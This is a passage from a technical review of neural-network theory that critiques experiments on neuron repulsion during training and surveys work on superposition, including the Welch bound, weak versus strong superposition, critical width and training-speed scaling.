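Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, looked for the repulsion during training. The experiment repeated Tian's setup with 71 positions, 2,048 neurons and the Adam optimiser. At five points in training, Xu picked the 200 pairs of neurons with the most similar activations and checked whether B_jl had the predicted sign. The medians over five runs with squared activations were as follows.

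| Epoch | Cosine of the most similar pairs | Agreement with the sign rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 86.5 per cent |
| 100 | 0.22 | 89.5 per cent |
| 175 | 0.40 | 95.5 per cent |
| 250 | 0.59 | 97.0 per cent |
| 300 | 0.64 | 98.5 per cent |

In one run with ReLU neurons, agreement rose from 91 per cent at epoch 100 to 100 per cent at epoch 500. Xu concludes that the theorem holds in practice for both activation functions and that the repulsion becomes visible late in training.

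But the sign rule is a consequence of matrix inversion, so it holds for every network at every moment, including an untrained one. Agreement below 100 per cent can't mean that repulsion was absent. To save computation, Xu replaced P, which leaves out the two neurons being compared, with a matrix P' that includes them. This substitution should not produce misses either. Writing A for F^T F,

F^T P' F = A − ABA = ηAB = ηI − η²B

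so for two different neurons, f_j · P' f_l is exactly −η² B_jl, and the signs must always be opposite. The misses are therefore numerical errors. With η = 0.0002, the factor η² is 4 × 10⁻⁸, and rounding can easily flip the sign of such small quantities. The rise in agreement probably means that the calculation became less sensitive to rounding, rather than that a new force appeared.

The median cosine of the most similar pairs of neurons rose from 0.20 to 0.64, though it should have fallen if repulsion kept neurons apart. In the ReLU run, it reached 1.00 by epoch 700. These are only 200 of about 2.1 million pairs, and the 200 may differ between measurements. An overall measure of overlap between neurons stayed below 0.04. Still, other influences outweighed repulsion for the pairs on which it should be strongest.

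Part of the reason is that neurons sharing a frequency have little room to spread apart. If a neuron has squared activations and a single frequency, its activation vector must lie in an eight-dimensional space. The layer has 2,048 neurons, far more than the task needs. If all of them specialise, at least one of the 35 frequencies must have 59 or more neurons. For 59 unit vectors in eight dimensions, the average squared cosine between pairs is at least 0.11, however strongly the neurons repel each other.

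A better test would change the force, for example by removing the off-diagonal entries of B from the gradient during training, and compare how many neurons end up on each frequency with and without the change.

### A signature in the weight updates

Xu also looked for a sign of repulsion in the updates to the hidden weights, by measuring how much of the variation in the most recent 20 updates lay along each of their main directions. With squared activations, the updates became concentrated in two directions at about epoch 174 in all 15 runs. Late in training, the second direction was about 300 times as strong as the third, compared with 1.3 times in control runs without weight decay. With ReLU neurons, this two-direction pattern never appeared, and one direction dominated.

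Xu interprets the two directions as the result of repulsion consolidating redundant neurons, because they appear at about the time agreement with the sign rule passes 95 per cent. But the signature appeared about 35 epochs after the network had reached 99 per cent accuracy on new sums, so it can't explain how the network came to generalise. The sign rule also holds for ReLU networks, which don't show the signature. And the control runs differ in more than repulsion, because without weight decay little is left to drive learning once the network has fitted its examples.

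The two update directions also can't be counted as two features, because each is a list of changes to all 290,816 hidden weights and can involve every neuron and frequency at once. Two directions would also appear if the weights followed a smooth curve, since 20 consecutive updates would then lie mostly along the direction of travel and the direction in which the path is bending.

To explain why ReLU networks differ, Xu cites Tian's theorem that squared neurons memorise one example each while ReLU neurons spread over several. But that theorem assumes every training example has the same answer, whereas Xu's networks were trained on many answers and learned to generalise. The detector also gave false alarms in the control runs when its window was 5 or 10 updates. In a separate set of longer runs with the same weight decay, the late ratio was only 6.8. Xu tested one width and one optimiser,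 and did not test the theorems on missing features and Muon.

### Examples repel while neurons line up

An older theory helps explain why neurons can become more alike even though a network has to keep different inputs apart. Jacot, Hongler and colleagues rewrote the loss of a deep network with weight decay in terms of the hidden representations of the training examples instead of the weights (*Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs*, 2022). They used the smallest weights that map each layer's representations to the next layer's, which turns the penalty on the weights into a penalty on the representations.

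In the model ŷ = b a x with x = 1 and target 6, let z = a be the hidden value. The output weight has to be 6/z, so the penalty a² + b² becomes

z² + 36/z²

The first term pulls z towards zero, and the second pushes it away. They balance at z = √6, and minimising the squared weights directly gives the same solution.

With several examples, the second term separates those that need different outputs. Let H be the matrix of hidden vectors, one column per example. When those vectors are linearly independent, the smallest linear readout that produces the outputs Y' (again one column per example) has the squared size

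Tr(Y'^T Y' (H^T H)^(−1))

This contains the inverse of a matrix of dot products, like Tian's B, but the dot products are between examples instead of neurons. For two hidden vectors of length one, the readout costs are:

| Cosine between hidden vectors | Orthogonal outputs of length one | Same output of length one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 1.05 |

Examples with different outputs repel each other, and examples with the same output attract.

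Neurons behave differently, because nothing in the cost separates two ReLU neurons whose activations on the training set are proportional. The forces on them are proportional too, so one is in equilibrium exactly when the other is. Jacot and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons on 42 images of the digits 7, 8 and 9. The images clustered by digit, while the neurons in each hidden layer lined up along three rays from the origin. The cosine of 1.00 in Xu's ReLU run is consistent with this result, although that network was far larger and had a different task.

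Neurons on the same ray are redundant, and Jacot and colleagues used this to bound the number of neurons a network needs. A network with ReLU-like activations, trained on N examples with weight decay, can attain any local minimum of the loss with at most N(N + 1) neurons per hidden layer. The loss depends on a hidden layer only through two symmetric N × N matrices of dot products between examples, one from before the nonlinearity and one from after, which together have N(N + 1) independent entries. Each neuron adds one term to this pair of matrices, and by Carathéodory's theorem, a sum of such terms with non-negative weights never needs more terms than there are independent entries.

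They also constructed a dataset with a local minimum that requires N²/4 neurons, so no bound that grows more slowly than N² can hold in general. For the 2,016 sums in Tian's training set, N(N + 1) is about 4.1 million, far more than the 2,048 neurons in the experiment. In simulations with handwritten digits and with a teacher network, adding neurons stopped lowering the loss at widths far below the bound. The bound applies to the smallest network that can reach a minimum, but training a larger network does not necessarily remove its redundant neurons.

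## How width and sparsity decide which features get a direction (2025 to 2026)

A network with more neurons than it needs can use several for the same feature, but language models seem to have far more features than dimensions. In the toy model of superposition, which compresses features into a narrow layer and reconstructs them with a ReLU, the directions of a handful of features form pairs and polygons. With thousands of features, the exact shapes matter less than the average overlap between two directions and the average number of features active at once.

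### The Welch bound

The lower bound of n(n − m)/m on the total squared overlap of n unit-length directions in m dimensions covers n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the average squared overlap is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

This is a form of the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974. For 10,000 directions it gives:

| Dimensions | Lowest possible average squared overlap | Square root (typical cosine) | Average for random directions |
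|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.03 | 0.0010 |

The squared components of a unit vector along m perpendicular axes add up to one, so for a random direction each averages 1/m, which is the value in the last column. Repulsion can therefore improve on random directions by only 1 per cent in 100 dimensions and 10 per cent in 1,000 dimensions.

According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), directions reach the bound if and only if they form a tight frame. The paper also shows that the largest overlap must be at least the typical cosine in the table. It can equal that minimum only if all the overlaps have the same size, which is possible for at most m(m + 1)/2 directions in m dimensions. In 100 dimensions the limit is 5,050, so among 10,000 directions some pairs must overlap by more than the minimum.

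Even these small overlaps add up when many features are active. Suppose an average input has E active features, with values spread evenly between 0 and 2, so their average square is 4/3. Their contributions to another feature's readout have mixed signs, so the squares of the contributions add, and the cross-talk has a variance of about (4/3)E times the average squared overlap. With E = 50, the typical size of the cross-talk is 0.81 in 100 dimensions and 0.24 in 1,000. An active feature averages 1, so in the 100-dimensional layer the noise is almost as large as the signal.

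### Weak and strong superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used weight decay to control how many features the toy model represents. Most of their models had 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, and inputs had one active feature on average. The frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α. They also tried a "negative" weight decay, which pulls every direction towards length one.

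They counted a feature as represented if its direction was longer than one half. With strong weight decay, the model represented about as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest, which they call weak superposition. With little or negative weight decay, it represented nearly all the features, which they call strong superposition. The loss depends on width differently in the two regimes.

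In weak superposition, the error comes from the features the model drops, so the loss is roughly 4/3 times the sum of their frequencies. If the frequencies follow a power law with exponent α greater than 1, and the model keeps the m most common features, that sum falls as 1/m^(α − 1). The loss doesn't follow a power law if the frequencies don't. For α = 1.5, doubling the width removes 29 per cent of the loss.

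In strong superposition, the error comes from interference and grows with the squared overlaps between feature directions. These average about 1/m, where m is the width, so doubling the width halves the loss. This estimate isn't an exact solution of the model, but it matched the experiments well. In larger models with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, Liu and colleagues fitted the loss to a power of 1/m. The fitted power was 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 when they fell linearly.

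The rule fails when a few features are far more common than the rest. In that case, roughly the m²/2 most common features had small, unusually even overlaps with one another. If their error is negligible, the loss comes only from the rarer features and should fall as 1/m^(2(α − 1)), which is faster than 1/m when α exceeds 1.5. Liu and colleagues conjecture this scaling, and the measured exponents were close to 2(α − 1).

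They then studied open language models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and used its vector in the output layer as its direction. The average squared cosine between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses on four text collections with a constant plus a term proportional to a power of 1/m. The constant represents uncertainty in the text that no model can remove, and the fitted power was 0.91 ± 0.04.

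I would not put much weight on the first measurement, because random vectors have an average squared cosine of 1/m too.

The second is more informative, but the wider models in these families also have more layers, so the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer layers should also contribute to the loss, and that this contribution might shrink at a similar rate. The results are consistent with strong superposition in language models, but they don't establish that overlap between token vectors explains why larger models are better.

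### Equally useful features, unequal treatment

In those experiments, weight decay caused the model to drop features. *Emergent phases of superposition*, by Guo, Liu and Gore (September 2026), removes weight decay and makes all features equally common and important. Narrow models still dropped some of them. With n = 10,000 features and E = 50 active on average, the lengths of the directions fell into two groups, one close to zero and the other of order one. As the width increased, more features joined the second group, until the first group was empty at a critical width. The narrow models were also in superposition, because they always represented more features than they had dimensions.

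The critical width follows from comparing the cost of dropping a feature with the cost of representing it. A dropped feature contributes an error whenever it is active, which happens in a fraction E/n of inputs. The expected cost is about

(4/3) E/n

whatever the width.

A represented feature suffers from cross-talk, with a variance σ² of about 4E/(3m) if the model represents every feature. The feature is inactive in 199 of 200 inputs, and on those inputs the cross-talk would look like a weak signal. A negative bias of size b suppresses it. Because inactive inputs are so much more common than active ones, the best b is about σ√(2 log(n/E)), with natural logarithms. The bias also lowers the readout when the feature is active. A longer direction can correct this on average, but not for every value between 0 and 2, and a squared error of b²/4 remains. The expected cost is therefore

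(E/n)(b²/4) = (2/3) (E²/(nm)) log(n/E)

The two costs are equal at m = (E/2) log(n/E), which is 132 for n = 10,000 and E = 50. The critical width is twice as large, because each extra feature also adds cross-talk to all the others. If the model represents only r features, fewer of the active ones cause cross-talk, and each represented feature's cost shrinks by the factor r/n. The total over all features is then

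(4E/3) [ 1 − r/n + (r/n)² E log(n/E)/(2m) ]

This is lowest at r/n = m/(E log(n/E)), or at r = n if that ratio exceeds one. Every feature gets a direction once the width reaches

m* = E log(n/E) = 50 × 5.30 ≈ 265

At a width of 132, representing all 10,000 features would give the same loss as dropping them all, but representing half of them cuts the loss by a quarter. A model can therefore represent some features and drop others that are identical to them, because representing some well gives a lower loss than representing all of them badly.

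For 10,000 features, the formula gives these values:

| Active features per input | Critical width | Features per dimension at that width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 145 |
| 50 | 265 | 38 |
| 200 | 782 | 13 |

The critical width's scaling with E log(n/E) is more reliable than the exact widths the formula gives. The derivation assumes that cross-talk is small, but at a width of 265 its typical size is 0.5, and the bias would have to be 1.6, more than the average value of an active feature. The factor in front of E log(n/E) also depends on how much feature values vary, and happens to equal 1 for values between 0 and 2. The formula predicts a smaller critical width for less variable values, but the trained models needed a larger one. Guo and colleagues predicted the direction of this effect correctly only when they minimised their approximate loss numerically. In their plots for E = 50, they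 treat trained models as fully representing the features from a width of 350.

The 1/m law applies only well above the critical width. There, the loss is proportional to E² log(n/E)/m, so doubling the width halves the loss, and doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples it. Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from dropped features, and it is proportional to E and barely depends on width.

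A similar width appears when the directions are fixed and a decoder only has to tell which features are active. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) studied features that are either on or off. They proved that if the directions form a nearly tight frame with small overlaps, a ReLU readout with a suitable bias succeeds with high probability for up to about m/log n active features, ignoring a constant factor. For E active features, this guarantee needs a width of order E log n. The nonlinearity matters a great deal here. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map that can recover every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features.

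### The minimum and the trained model

The formula for m* describes the minimum of an approximate loss. It assumes that the represented directions have equal lengths and form a tight frame, and that cross-talk follows a bell curve. For the true loss, Guo and colleagues rely on the familiar comparison with an opposite pair, where placing a new feature opposite an existing one removes an error of order E/n and introduces an error of order (E/n)². The minimum for sparse, independent features therefore always involves some superposition.

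The two groups of lengths, the number of represented features and the measured losses all come from trained models. Guo and colleagues used the Adam optimiser without weight decay for 30,000 steps, with a new batch of n inputs at every step. Each direction started as a random vector of length one, and each bias started at zero. Training therefore removed the missing features, which had full-length directions at the start, whereas a weak mode in a linear network can be missing because it failed to grow from small weights. Because the features were statistically identical, only chance can have decided which ones survived.

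Training for 50,000 steps gave the same results, and ten runs with different random seeds barely differed. The trained models' loss was slightly above the minimum because the biases of dropped features usually ended up negative. The best output for a dropped feature is its average value, 0.005, but with a negative bias the ReLU outputs zero and the bias gets no gradient, so it stays negative. This adds only about 0.4 per cent to the loss from dropping the feature.

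To study the overlaps, Guo and colleagues trained a variant in which all directions had to have the same length. Above the critical width, its loss was almost the same as the original model's. The variance of the overlaps reached the Welch bound, so training could not reduce it further. But training did change the distribution of the cross-talk, making large positive values rarer than in a bell curve. Only positive cross-talk gets through the ReLU, so this change lowered the loss slightly below the prediction. One would also expect this change from the toy model's one-sided repulsion.

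Features can overlap after too little training even if they would not overlap at the minimum of the loss. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes toy models with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for every feature to have its own direction. When each feature was absent from 99 per cent of inputs, about 82 per cent of features still counted as superposed, because rare features appeared in few training batches and the models needed more steps than they got. This problem is less likely to have affected Guo and colleagues' runs, since each feature was active about 50 times in every batch.

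Unequal frequencies raise the critical width, because the rarest features get their directions last. They also lower the loss, because common features take up more of the space and have less cross-talk. The split into two groups disappears if the frequencies are too skewed. When frequencies were proportional to 1/i², there was no split, and the lengths varied smoothly from common features to rare ones. Guo and colleagues put the limit at an exponent of about 1, which is roughly the exponent Liu and colleagues found for token frequencies.

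The length of a feature's direction is a poor guide to the feature's importance in these models. Common features tended to have longer directions in Liu and colleagues' strongly superposed models, but shorter ones in Guo and colleagues' models. The experiments differed in weight decay, sparsity and skew, any of which might explain the difference.

### Training speed

Superposition also affects how quickly the loss falls during training. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (February 2026), Zixin Jessie Chen, Hao Chen, Liu and Gore trained student models to copy a teacher model that multiplies each of 1,024 features by its own fixed factor. Feature i occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^a, and its factor is 1/i^b.

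The student without superposition is a single trained matrix with a dimension for every feature. It learns feature i at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency, so by time t it has learned the features up to about i = t^(1/a). The remaining error is the sum of 1/i^(a + 2b) over all the others, which gives

loss ∝ t^(−(a + 2b − 1)/a)

For a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is 0.09, so training ten times longer reduces the loss by 19 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for an exponent of 1.

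The student with superposition first compresses the features into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions with a fixed random matrix. It then multiplies the compressed vector by a trained matrix, maps the result back with the transpose of the random matrix, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. In the middle of training, the loss fell roughly as 1/t for all the frequencies and factors tested. Random mixing gives every part of the trained matrix a blend of common and rare features, so the student learns them all at similar rates. Later the loss levelled off, because the narrow layer can't represent all the features accurately.

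The advantage of superposition depends on the task. At b = 1/2, the largest b in the main experiments, the exponent without superposition reaches 1 for every a, so superposition no longer improves the rate.

Repulsion can't explain the faster training, because the feature directions were fixed in the main experiments. When the researchers trained the directions too, the exponents were 1.08, 0.99 and 0.99 for the three widths, and the loss was only slightly lower. It is unknown why the exponent should be 1. A linear version of the theory explains the shared learning rate but not the exponent, which appears only with the ReLU and the bias. The student without superposition had no ReLU or bias, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of superposition.

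### When overlap helps

The cost of cross-talk in the critical width calculation assumes that features are independent. If they are correlated, cross-talk can carry information about the feature it lands on. Take three features where the third always equals the sum of the first two, and store them in a plane with these overlaps:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
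| Feature 2 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Feature 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

For the values 3, 1 and 4, the readout of the first feature is 2 − 1/3 + 4/3 = 3. The other two readouts are also exact. Two thirds of each readout comes from the feature itself and one third comes from cross-talk, without a ReLU. If the features were independent, the same directions would cause errors.

Prieto and colleagues use the term linear superposition for features whose directions overlap but which a linear decoder can still recover. In their toy model of word occurrences in Wikipedia, the directions for the twelve months all overlapped with one another, yet a linear decoder recovered 98 per cent of their variance. In a model with 800 dimensions, 522 of the most frequent words passed their test for linear superposition, while 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder.

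Some words depended on both mechanisms. The model could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the passages containing the word. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

Elhage and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 2022. Correlated features tended to take orthogonal directions where possible and to lie side by side otherwise, and sometimes they merged. Features that rarely occurred together tended to take opposite directions. Ivanov and colleagues make a similar distinction between incidental interference, where unrelated features such as marine biology and abstract algebra reuse the same dimensions, and structural interference, which reflects a relation in the data.

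Guo and colleagues tested only correlations that treat all features alike, which they introduced by making the number of active features vary more from input to input. This raised the critical width, because inputs with many active features have more cross-talk. But no feature was more correlated with some features than with others, so the model could not benefit from placing related features near each other. If all features were always active together with equal strength, a single dimension would be enough. Correlation can therefore raise or lower the width a model needs, and the number of active features doesn't determine which.

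Regular arrangements can also arise without correlated features. Networks trained on clock arithmetic place numbers on a circle even when no two numbers occur together more often than others. Prieto and colleagues explain that such a network represents two features, the sine and cosine of an angle, and that plotting the numbers by these features produces the circle. Ten points on the circle are therefore ten pairs of values for the same two features, which need not overlap.

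For real text, there may be no single critical width. As Prieto and colleagues widened their model, the directions for the months became nearly orthogonal at a width where those for the first ten Roman numerals were still overlapping and ordered. They have no general theory of when a model will use correlations and when it will filter out interference.
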